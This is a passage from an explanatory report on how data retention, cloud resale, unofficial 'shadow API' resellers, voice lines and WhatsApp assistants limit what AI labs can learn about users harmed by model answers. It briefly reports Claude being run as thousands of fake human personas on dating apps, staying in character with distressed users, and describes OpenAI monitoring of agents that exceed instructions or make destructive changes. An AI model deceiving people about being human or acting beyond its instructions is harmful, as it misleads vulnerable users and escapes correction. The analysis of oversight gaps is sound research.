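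According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, early testers included Microsoft and Databricks. The article also noted that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim until the company published the technical paper it had promised for September.

OpenAI's developer guide now lists the system among its data controls and refers customers to the technical paper and a setup guide. Customers who want to use the system with zero data retention (ZDR) must provide their own storage. The developer guide does not explain how the software reads text that employees cannot, or give the software's error rates.

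The guide also limits the promise of zero retention. With advance written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and keep that customer's text in encrypted logs, which its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it. Anthropic, for its part, has made exceptions to retention, so the two companies' positions are closer than the public dispute suggested.

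*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, outlines the technology that could support such a system. It covers confidential computing, in which hardware shields data from the operator of the machine that processes it, and remote attestation, which lets a customer check what software the machine is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Incidents that involve an injury are especially difficult because investigators usually need to know what the model told the person.

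### Who holds the data on Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock's terms allow data to be retained without being given to the model's maker, although AWS initially presented them differently. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model only with the provider_data_share setting, which AWS's documentation at the time described as an instruction to AWS to "retain and share data with model providers".

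AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of whether data left AWS. AWS warned in its launch post that data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said on its help page that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis, a security research firm, noted the discrepancy and suggested that both statements could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where AWS stored it.

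AWS has since changed the terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 should now choose a setting called aws_review. With this setting, AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its own staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. The old setting still works, but AWS now calls it legacy and says it does not cause any sharing.

On Amazon Bedrock, the traffic AWS keeps depends on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS retains all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 and may have people review what its classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic. It keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, even if the customer's account permits human review. An auditor therefore needs to know which model answered and how the customer set up the account.

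Customers eligible for EFS have zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will retain their traffic for up to 30 days too. The plan is to let those customers supply their own storage and encryption keys.

If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the address on the customer's account to ask for information, and it may suspend the customer if it gets no reply. AWS can hold both of a patient's questions while Anthropic holds neither, but AWS is looking for abuse, and neither company knows whether the patient's ankles got better.

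### Patterns across requests and confidentiality

Axios reported an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an ordinary engineer, but together they may reveal an attack. In an August risk report, Anthropic used the same argument to defend its retention rule, which it predicted would be unpopular and could hurt its business.

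The argument applies just as well to injuries, as with the questions about ibuprofen and swollen ankles.

The case for confidentiality also starts with users. A patient who tells a clinic's assistant about an illness expects the clinic to keep it private, and a law firm's client expects the same of the firm. Customers told Anthropic that their rules restrict who may see privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, and that their own staff have the training and clearance to review them. The Next Web noted that retention by AI companies is difficult to approve under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and under the rules for health and financial records. Securosis, writing about the original Bedrock terms, warned that giving Anthropic access would require new data-processing agreements and could expose the data to demands from US authorities.

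Retention can also reduce coverage if it drives customers away. A hospital that cannot let Anthropic keep its logs for 30 days might switch to an older Claude model with zero data retention (ZDR), or to another company. Anthropic would then learn less about the hospital's patients than under a milder rule.

For finding injuries, it makes more sense to leave the text with the customer and send the customer the alerts, if the customer has the staff to handle them. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. The large banks that helped design EFS have security teams to investigate, but a charity with two engineers and a phone line may have nobody who can interpret an alert.

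### Whether these systems would detect an injury

The table sets out what each arrangement is meant to find.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who receives alerts | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's default logs | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Policy violations |
| OpenAI's ordinary ZDR | The customer, if it keeps a copy | OpenAI | Violations within a single request |
| Private Safety Processing with ZDR | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Misuse across requests, and agents that exceed their instructions |
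| Anthropic's 30-day rule, direct access | Anthropic | Anthropic | Misuse across requests |
| EFS with customer-owned storage | The customer | The customer | Serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen credentials |
| Fable models on Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS | Abuse |

None of them is designed to detect a wrong answer about ibuprofen. Classifiers may flag a user in crisis even under ZDR, because the checks on single requests continue.

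OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that looks for something closer to harm to users. The system checks whether an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, is following the user's instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI tells customers that a flag does not mean the user broke a rule. The system could therefore help someone whose files an agent had wrongly deleted.

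It would not help the patient, because its alerts concern data transfers, data access and destructive activity, plus a category for anything else. It also doesn't cover Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's main APIs for text. And because it checks actions while the agent keeps working, the damage may already have happened when the alert arrives.

The software in Private Safety Processing and EFS reads related requests together and can alert the customer without showing the text to the lab. In principle, it could look for people who describe new symptoms after asking for medical advice and alert the clinic, which could then call the patient. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists such a signal in its announcement. Adding one would require deciding how many false alarms a clinic should handle, since most people who mention swollen ankles have not been harmed by an AI system.

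### What a lab can require by contract

A lab can fill some of these gaps through its contracts. Some of the terms below already exist as rules or recommendations, and a lab could add the others. Labs usually suspend access when a customer breaks the terms, but this is hard to do to a clinic or a health line because it would cut off the patients too.

- **Send a stable code for every user.** A lab can spot a single code that sends thousands of messages, but it can't easily tell whether a plausible set of codes stands for real people. A code can also cover a whole household.
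- **Report how many people use the service, with their ages and languages.** The customer may know only how many accounts or phone numbers it has, and the lab has little to check the figures against.
- **Screen messages.** OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends its free Moderation API. A filter for forbidden content will let a wrong dose through, and OpenAI keeps no record of moderation requests, so a question that the customer blocks at this stage leaves no trace at the lab.
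- **Keep conversations for a set period and provide them after a serious injury.** The customer may have promised its own users not to store them, or may need a patient's consent to share them. The injury may also come to light after the period ends.
- **Answer alerts promptly.** Warnings may go to an email address that nobody reads, and an alert without a reason gives the customer little to investigate.
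- **Stop blocked users from returning.** A new email address produces a new hash, so the lab sees a new person. If the block was a mistake, a customer that enforces it well will keep an innocent user out.
- **Let users report harm, and forward serious cases to the lab.** A customer that reports an injury may expose itself to a lawsuit or lose its access. Contracts also have to define "serious", and legal duties to report differ from one place to another.
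- **Name any company that resells the service or builds on it.** A reseller that conceals where its answers come from is unlikely to comply.
- **Allow audits.** A lab with many customers can inspect only a few. Data-processing terms, such as those that OpenAI (2025) made part of its services agreement, usually limit a lab to handling personal data on the customer's instructions, so the lab may need the clinic's permission to study what happened to its patients.

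## Unofficial resellers and mislabelled models

Some businesses resell access to GPT, Claude or Gemini without the labs' permission. The labs can't see who the resellers' customers are, so they can't set terms for them. Those customers also can't be sure which model they are using.

### What counts as a shadow API

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "shadow API" for third-party services that sell indirect access to proprietary models, including in regions where the models' makers do not offer them. A shadow API must sell access on its own credentials or credits and must not publicly document where it sends requests. The definition therefore excludes Azure OpenAI, which is Microsoft's documented cloud channel, and OpenRouter, a gateway that discloses where it sends each request. It also excludes software that developers run themselves with their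 own keys.

Many users have ordinary reasons for turning to these services. OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended its regional limits to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions. Some people can't afford the official price or don't have a payment method that the lab accepts. Qian (2026), in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes customers in China including professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, some of whom pay as little as a tenth of the official price.

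Customers also include developers who build the models into their own products. A patient could use a health app without knowing that it relies on a reseller, and the app's developer may not know which model the reseller uses.

### How Zhang and colleagues audited the market

Zhang and colleagues looked for shadow APIs in the code that researchers publish with their papers. They began with the 2,113 papers accepted at the 2024 ICLR and ACL conferences that had public code. Of these, 92 used a language model's API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led to more projects and more addresses, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. This method would probably miss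 a reseller whose only customers were homework apps.

Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results, so someone investigating an injury a few months later might find nobody to ask.

The researchers tested three services in depth, which the paper calls A, E and H. They chose these services because they were popular, open to the public and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the three companies in the study. They compared eight models on each service, 24 endpoints in total, with the official APIs between September and December 2025.

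### What the fingerprints showed

Model fingerprinting identifies a model from its answers. Different models answer the same question in characteristically different ways, and a program can learn to tell them apart. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which developers usually add on purpose.

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that sends a model a set of questions, turns the answers into numbers and measures how far they are from the answers of known models. The match is the closest of the 60 models on the team's reference list.

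Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but were more than 25% further from the reference than the official API was.

Of the 11 mismatched endpoints, four resembled a small open model from another company. For example, GPT-4o-mini on service H looked like Qwen2.5-7B. Three resembled a different DeepSeek model from the one advertised, and in two of these cases a model without step-by-step reasoning seemed to have replaced one with it. The other four resembled a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so customers don't always get a worse model than the one advertised.

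The team also tested LLMmap on six endpoints it had set up itself, so it knew which model each one ran. The tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints on average.

Even so, a match is evidence, but not proof, of which model is answering. The model offered as GPT-5 on services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues would have expected a much larger drop from such a small model. LLMmap can only pick from its list of models, so the real source may have been a stronger model that was not on it.

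When a service sells one model and the fingerprint points to another, the team calls the mismatch a "deceptive model claim", but says that this does not establish the operator's intent. The team also does not apply its results to the other 14 services. Because the 45.83% is a share of endpoints rather than conversations, nobody can use it to estimate how many people received answers from the wrong model.

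### Worse answers from the right model

The largest drop in medical accuracy came from Gemini-2.5-flash, which passed the fingerprint test on all three shadow APIs. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, was 83.82% through Google's API but only about 37% through each shadow API. One question concerned a patient in labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official model chose the correct answer in all three runs, while all three shadow APIs chose the same wrong one every time.

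Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the real Gemini but switched off or reduced its reasoning to save money. They could not confirm this, and the nearly identical scores on three separate services remain unexplained. The drop was not typical. On 92% to 95% of the medical questions, GPT-5-mini on the same services and the official version were either both right or both wrong.

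The shadow APIs gave more harmful answers than the official API in some tests and less harmful answers in others. The team disguised harmful requests in several ways and had another model score the answers, with higher scores for more harmful ones. Under one attack, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 on service A, and on a second set of requests it scored 0.01 and 0.05. The increases for GPT-5-mini are large as ratios but tiny in absolute terms. These tests measure resistance to misuse and provide little evidence of whether a patient would get sound advice.

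Services selling newer models have similar problems. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Answers differed from the official ones on seven of the ten cheaper services and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. That suggests a link with price, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict accuracy. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) than the official API did for identical requests. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions, which might change the answers, or the services could just be counting tokens differently.

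### How resale distorts the count of users

An account that looks like one busy customer may belong to a reseller serving many people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that someone had used to draft a grant application for virus research. It turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

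Resellers can also make one user look like several. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that a single resale network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If a reseller spread requests at random over 200 accounts, a patient's question about ibuprofen and a later one about swollen ankles would have a 1 in 200 chance of reaching the lab under the same account. The lab could use safety identifiers to link them only if the reseller sent accurate ones.

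Some of the people affected don't know they are using AI. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used reseller accounts to run Claude as more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and over two weeks in April 2026 these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, the person disclosed serious illness or acute distress and Claude stayed in character. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, so no single exchange revealed the fraud. Anthropic had the text of the conversations, but the victims could hardly have reported being harmed by a model they didn't know they were using.

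### How mislabelling shifts the blame

Suppose an app tells a patient that they are talking to GPT-5, but it uses another model, which gives dangerous advice about ibuprofen. The patient would probably blame OpenAI. OpenAI might put the same question to GPT-5, get a good answer and close the complaint.

The MedQA results show how often such a check could mislead. On service A, Gemini-2.5-flash got 803 of 1,273 questions wrong in the first run, and the official model answered 619 of those correctly. If users had reported all 803 errors and Google had put each question to its own API once, it would have failed to reproduce 77% of the errors. For GPT-5-mini on the same service, the figure would have been 9%.

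A lab can also escape blame for an answer its model gave. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, then showed them the replies. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If one of those replies had hurt someone, the victim would have blamed Moonshot's Kimi model. The allegation rests on Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic competes with both companies. 林 (2026) reported in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry outside office hours.

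### Checking which model gave an answer

An investigator should first ask which app or service the person used, which model it advertised, and when the exchange took place. A screenshot of the model's name is weak evidence of which model replied, because the reseller controls the displayed name.

The best evidence of whether a lab's model produced an answer is the lab's own log. If the lab finds the same question and answer logged at the right time, its model almost certainly produced the answer. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that it didn't. The lab may already have deleted the log, the request may have gone through a cloud platform or an account with zero data retention, or the reseller may have changed the wording of the question or the answer.

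The investigator can also test the service, ideally by sending questions through the user's own route. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 LLMmap questions, followed by a statistical comparison with answers from the official API and at least three sessions on a separate set of test questions. The statistical comparison missed about 19% of substitutions in their controlled trial, so passing it doesn't prove that a service provides the model it advertises. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a less reliable shortcut, a fingerprint based on token counts that worked perfectly during development but had only 50% sensitivity on new cases.

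All these tests apply only to the day they are run. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of service and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had a different result. A service may also send only some requests to a substitute model. A test is therefore weak evidence about which model produced an earlier answer.

If the person saved the answer, its style is another clue to which model wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to name the lab whose model had written a single story, news article or opinion piece. The best were right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other labs. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude.

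That confusion limits how far an investigator can trust a verdict of "Claude". Suppose that 70 of 100 saved answers came from Claude and 30 from Kimi K3. If the detector correctly identifies 69 of the Claude answers but mistakes 20 of the Kimi answers for Claude, it will label 89 answers as Claude's, and 22% of those labels will be wrong.

Accuracy also drops on unfamiliar material. The method in *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) was right 74% of the time when both the subject area and the model version were new to it. According to *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), recent work suggests that attribution doesn't always carry over from one language to another. A two-sentence reply in Persian about a medicine would be much harder to attribute than an English short story.

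An investigator cannot establish which model the reseller supplied if nobody saved the answer, the lab has deleted its log and the reseller has closed. The investigator should then record the model as "advertised as GPT-5, unverified", and should not treat a good answer from the official GPT-5 as evidence that the complaint was false.

### Closing resellers' accounts

Labs have discussed resale mainly as a threat to their business and to national security. A Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026) describes a February memo in which OpenAI told a US House committee about networks of "unauthorized resellers". The memo focused on distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic raised the same concern that month and said new accounts replaced those it banned. By September, it was requiring the holders of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity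 and was trying to trace networks to the organisations behind them.

The published figures don't show how many ordinary users these measures affect. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers every kind of violation. Qian argues that US officials and Anthropic have misread a market in which a few AI labs buy alongside many more ordinary customers.

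Bans often fail to end access. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a US House committee found that Chinese users and firms still reached US models through resellers after labs tightened their controls. The operator of one research platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 returned within days.

While a reseller's account is open, the lab's classifiers can still check each message, and the model can respond carefully to someone in crisis. Closing the account may push that person to another reseller, where the lab will see the same messages under another name, or to a model with weaker safeguards. The platform Anthropic banned later sent biology questions to more permissive models.

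But a lab can do little with this contact, and it can't ask whether someone recovered. The reseller may also be harming its customers. Anthropic says operators of these services often save conversations without users' knowledge or consent, and that some sell them to AI companies. In May, Qian had described systematic harvesting as unverified, but reported warnings that leaked conversations could lead to fraud or blackmail.

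Reseller accounts give a lab some contact with users it can otherwise barely observe. That is a good reason to study the accounts' traffic before deleting it, though a weak one for leaving the accounts open. A lab that has identified a reseller could count the messages in each language that ask for medical advice or show distress, and keep only the totals. It would learn something about users missing from its consumer studies, though not how many there are.

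Cheaper official access would do more for people whose only obstacle is price, because the lab could then see their accounts directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest academic pricing and sponsored access for researchers. Neither would help a patient in a country where the lab refuses to sell its models.

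## Voice lines on basic phones and assistants inside messaging apps

The operator of a phone line or messaging assistant usually has a name, an address and a contract with the company whose model it uses, so an investigator can ask for its records. How useful they are depends on what the operator keeps, because part of a spoken exchange never becomes text, and messages often pass through companies that delete them within a month.

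### Following a call to Ask Viamo Anything

Ask Viamo Anything (AVA), the Zambian service that sends callers' questions to ChatGPT, is an option on the 667 phone line, which has played recorded messages about health, farming and the news since 2015. Viamo offered AVA to selected callers in May 2023 and to everyone on the line in November 2024. According to Deshpande's study, published by the mobile operators' association GSMA, government agencies approve the recorded messages in advance, but Viamo doesn't fully control the quality of AVA's answers.

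Information can drop out at almost every step of a call.

| Step | What disappears | Who may still have it |
|---|---|---|
| The caller speaks and software writes down the words | Tone, crying, other voices in the room and any word the software mishears | Viamo, if it keeps the recording |
| A filter discards harmful or sensitive questions | The whole question, as far as OpenAI is concerned | Viamo, if it logs what the filter discards |
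| ChatGPT answers | Little, since OpenAI receives the transcript and writes the reply | OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days, and Viamo, if it keeps a copy |
| A speech engine reads the answer aloud | Whether the caller heard all of it and understood | Viamo and the phone company MTN can infer part of this from the length of the call |

OpenAI stores calls to its own phone line, 1-800-ChatGPT, and their transcripts for a limited period. It links them to the caller's number and may review them. If a transcript looked odd, a reviewer could in principle listen to the call, which OpenAI can't do with AVA.

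Deshpande names the accuracy of speech software as a concern, especially in local languages, but gives no error rate. The usual measure, word error rate, would be of limited help because it counts all errors equally. It is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a mother asks, "Can I give my baby fifteen millilitres of this syrup?" If the software writes "fifty" for "fifteen", it has made one error in ten words, a rate of 10%. Writing "the" for "this" gives the same rate but doesn't change the dose.

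Mishearing can also make a dangerous dose seem safe. If a mother says "fifty" but ChatGPT receives "fifteen", it may tell her the dose is fine. OpenAI's log would then show a sensible question and answer. To find such cases, an operator could keep a sample of recordings with callers' consent, have people who know the local accents transcribe them, and count the errors in medicine names, numbers, ages and the word "not".

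If a call drops during a reply, the log still contains the full reply, including the part the caller never heard. The caller might hear a dose but miss the warning about who should not take the medicine. Viamo instructs the model to keep its answers short, which makes this less likely. An operator could also compare the length of each spoken reply with the time the caller stayed on the line, to look for replies that were cut off.

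### What the Zambian figures cover

Between May 2023 and January 2025, about 36,000 people asked AVA roughly 614,000 questions, an average of 17 each. AVA responded to 95% of the questions, after three seconds on average. Viamo supplied these figures for Deshpande's study.

That leaves about 30,700 questions without a response. Some were probably empty, because early callers often didn't understand how to use the service, and Viamo had to add example questions. The filter may have discarded others, and a bad line may account for some. The same 5% could include someone who stayed silent and someone who asked about suicide. The 95% includes wrong answers and may include spoken refusals, so it doesn't measure quality.

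In a sample of 344 daily users, 37% were under 18 and another 41% were between 18 and 24. OpenAI's large ChatGPT study did not include users under 18. The callers' ages are uncertain because callers may share phones and neither Viamo nor the GSMA validated the data.

The breakdown by topic comes from 730 questions, about 0.1% of the total. Health made up 23%, education 21% and agriculture 7%. Many of the health questions were about sexually transmitted infections and sexuality. A sample this small can show the common topics but could easily miss a rare and dangerous one.

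The pilot ran only in English, the first language of about 2% of Zambians. So most callers were probably using a second language, and people who speak no English could not use AVA.

Deshpande's main evidence of benefit is that AVA users called more often, averaging 25 calls in the 20 weeks after the launch, compared with 5 in the 20 weeks before. But Viamo had chosen them partly because they already called frequently, and people may also call again because the first answer didn't help. Deshpande suggests comparing 667 callers who use AVA with those who don't, which could come closer to measuring its effect on their lives.

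### Need and danger among discarded questions

AVA has built-in alerts for hate, threats, violence and self-harm. None of the pilot's first 555 questions triggered an alert, and Viamo took this as a sign that people were using the service safely.

The 555 questions are too few to support that conclusion. At the rate OpenAI reported for suicidal thoughts in ChatGPT messages (0.05%), they would include 0.3 such messages on average, while 614,000 questions would include about 300. The rate on a Zambian phone line could be quite different. The alerts also depend on the transcript, so they could miss "I want to die" if the software writes "I want to dye".

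Voice services have good reasons to discard some questions. Many callers are children, and a bad answer to a person in danger can be worse than none. Other people may also be listening, since some users told the GSMA they play answers aloud to classmates. Viamo agrees on the limits with its clients, which include aid agencies.

The filter can nevertheless shut out callers who need help. It covers violence, which many people on the 667 line want to know about. Gender-based violence was the largest named topic among the recorded messages callers listened to, at 24%. (Another breakdown in the same study lists gender as a whole at 8% of content, so the two presumably count different things.) A woman who has listened to recorded advice about violence at home might then ask AVA about her husband and get no answer.

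No record of her question would remain unless Viamo logs what the filter discards. Deshpande also mentions instructions that stop the model from answering on certain subjects. Questions stopped that way would still reach OpenAI, which could keep a record of both the question and the refusal. An auditor needs to know which method stopped a question before deciding whom to ask about it.

To protect callers and still keep some evidence, an operator can delete the words of a discarded question but keep a count by subject, month and region. It can also play a recorded message and offer to transfer the call to a person. Viamo's *AI made accessible through a phone call* now lists referrals, call transfers and callbacks among what AVA can offer, and human review and escalation among its controls. Viamo adds that the right safeguards depend on the deployment, so an auditor still has to ask which ones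 a given line uses.

### Newer voice lines and the Nigerian trial

Deshpande lists further AVA pilots in Botswana, Ghana, Nigeria, the Democratic Republic of Congo (in French) and Pakistan (in Urdu). In some markets people can also send questions by SMS, according to the technology news site Techsoma. Viamo also runs a more specialised service, Ask An Expert, and has adopted tools that limit answers to material from partner organisations. A reviewer can check such an answer against its source, which is much easier than judging answers on any subject.

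Phone companies have started their own services. Benamara (2026), in *Leveraging AI to Bypass the Smartphone Barrier and Advance Digital Inclusion*, describes MTN's Miss Baza, which answers spoken questions from basic phones in four languages. When the phone company also runs the assistant, one company may hold the caller's number, the call record and the question. It could more easily find a caller who had received dangerous advice than Viamo and MTN could together, but a leak or a police request would also expose more information.

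In June 2025 Viamo and PATH, a global health non-profit, began a trial in Nigeria with much closer supervision. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a plan for 100 community health extension workers in Kano and Oyo states to call a free line for advice on diagnosis and treatment. These workers treat people in rural areas, often with limited training and no specialist to consult. The trial would continue until the line had logged about 3,000 patient encounters, or 30 per worker.

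A panel of medical experts was to read the transcripts within the hour and check that the advice was safe, accurate and in line with Nigeria's national guidelines. If not, an expert would phone the health worker with the correct information, and the worker would follow a set procedure to reach the patient and change the treatment. The panel thus supplies the correct answer, which an automatic classifier lacks.

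The design still leaves gaps. Experts who read transcripts may not notice a misheard dose. An hour is too long to wait if a patient is bleeding heavily. Health workers are better able than a teenager to question a strange answer, so results from this group may not apply to the public. Because the experts correct bad advice, the trial can measure unsafe answers better than the injuries they would have caused. PATH announced the trial days after recruitment began, so this account covers only what the team planned.

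Similar review may be affordable on a public line. AVA's 614,000 questions over about 20 months come to roughly 1,000 a day. If a reviewer needed two minutes per question, reading them all would take about 33 hours of work a day, or four to five people on eight-hour shifts. Reading only the health questions, which are 23% of the total, would take one person just under eight hours a day. Software would have to pick out those questions correctly, and some would be in languages that few clinicians speak.

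### Encryption in chats with a business

People who type to a messaging assistant avoid transcription errors, but they reach the operator through a service that the app's owner controls. Meta's WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, which normally means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. A message to a business goes to a system that the business has chosen, which other companies may run.

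Suppose a farmer asks a WhatsApp assistant how much pesticide to spray. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* describes how messages reach businesses that use its Cloud API, the service that connects their software to WhatsApp. The message travels encrypted from the farmer's phone to the Cloud API, which manages the keys for the business. The Cloud API decrypts the message and forwards it to the assistant's operator, who sends the text to a lab's model and returns the reply by the same route.

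| Company | Can it read the question? | What does it know about the farmer? | How long does it keep the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Its Cloud API decrypts it | Phone number and message times | Up to 30 days |
| The assistant's operator | Yes | Phone number, chat history and anything the farmer has told it | As long as its own rules and the law allow |
| The lab | Yes, if the operator sends it | Only what the operator passes on | Up to 30 days by default at OpenAI |

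Meta processes the messages for the business, following its instructions. WhatsApp separately looks for unusual sending patterns and collects spam reports from users. Neither would reveal that the assistant had recommended too much pesticide.

The company used to distinguish more clearly between business chats that were end-to-end encrypted and those that were not. Facebook's *Making It Easier to Manage Business Conversations on WhatsApp* (2020) said the company did not consider a chat end-to-end encrypted if a vendor ran the connection for the business, even if that vendor was Facebook, but did if the business hosted the connection itself. According to Wati, which sells WhatsApp tools to businesses, Meta retired the self-hosted version in October 2025 and now supports only the Cloud API. WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* says that the business's own privacy practices apply once it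 has received a message, and that the business may have other companies process the chat.

WhatsApp's rules also make it harder to check on people afterwards. A business can send ordinary replies only within 24 hours after the user writes. To ask the farmer a week later whether anyone had fallen ill, the operator would need to use a message template approved in advance. Since 1 October 2026 Meta has also charged businesses for ordinary replies, so even a follow-up question sent within the 24 hours can cost money.

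An operator may also have trouble using what it learns. According to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, WhatsApp's terms restrict the use of business chat data to develop or improve AI models, even if the data is anonymous or aggregated. An operator should check those terms before it gives a lab a set of dangerous answers to train on.

SMS has no end-to-end encryption, so the phone company can read the messages. But an SMS service can send someone a message a week later without waiting for them to write first.

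### Assistants for mothers, farmers and health workers

Charities and social enterprises already run messaging assistants in health and farming. Sajid's *AI for Impact at Scale*, a GSMA collection of case studies, includes three that work in local languages. PROMPTS, from Jacaranda Health, sends pregnant women and new mothers information by SMS. FarmerChat, from Digital Green, answers questions from farmers and from the extension workers who advise them. ASHABot, from Khushi Baby, supports community health workers in India.

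Sajid credits PROMPTS and Khushi Baby's tools with improving the health of mothers and children, and FarmerChat with making farming advice faster and more efficient. The organisations behind all three contributed to the research. Even if the benefits are real, a service that helps most of its users can still give dangerous advice to a few. To judge its safety, an auditor would need to know how many conversations staff reviewed, how many answers they found unsafe and how many of the people affected they reached.

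Staff can choose conversations for review either to estimate how often answers are unsafe or to reach more of the people who received them. Suppose they read a random 2,000 of a service's 40,000 monthly conversations and find 10 with unsafe answers. They have a fair estimate of the rate, 0.5%, and can contact 10 people, but about 190 more unsafe conversations probably remain among the 38,000 that nobody read. If staff instead read the 2,000 conversations that software ranks as most dangerous, they may reach many more people, but they can't calculate the overall rate from what they find. They could do both by also reading a small random sample.

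The person at risk may also not be the one who types the question. When a health worker asks ASHABot about a patient, the account belongs to the worker, and the patient appears only in the text, if at all. A worker who gets a wrong answer may repeat it to dozens of families, and the operator would need the worker's help to find those families, as in the Nigerian trial. With FarmerChat, the harm may be a failed crop that nobody notices until harvest, long after a 30-day log has been deleted.

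### When ChatGPT left WhatsApp

OpenAI also ran its own assistant on WhatsApp, so it was both the lab and the operator. According to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025), more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there by October 2025.

That month Meta changed its terms to bar AI companies from offering general-purpose assistants through its business interface, starting 15 January 2026. A travel company, for example, could still use AI to answer its customers. The change forced ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity off the interface but left Meta's own assistant available.

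This interrupted the record of how people used ChatGPT. Users who linked their WhatsApp number to a ChatGPT account before the deadline could keep their history. OpenAI warned everyone else that their conversations would not transfer automatically afterwards and that WhatsApp did not support exporting them.

A change like this can also distort measured rates of harm. In a hypothetical country, 1 million people use the ChatGPT app, and 0.15% of them (1,500) show signs of distress. Another 500,000 use ChatGPT on WhatsApp, where the rate is 0.3% (also 1,500 people). When WhatsApp access ends, 200,000 of its users, with the same rate as the rest, move to the app. The app now has 2,100 people in distress among 1.2 million users, or 0.175%. The measured rate has risen by a sixth, though nobody's condition has changed, and OpenAI can no longer observe the 900 distressed people who didn't move.

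Competition authorities soon restored part of rival assistants' access to WhatsApp. Meta readmitted them in Italy from 16 February, and in Brazil and the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from 11 March, charging a fee per message in each case. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) says that the fee appeared equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. Meta stopped charging in Europe on 13 May, and on 9 June the Commission ordered it to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 2025.

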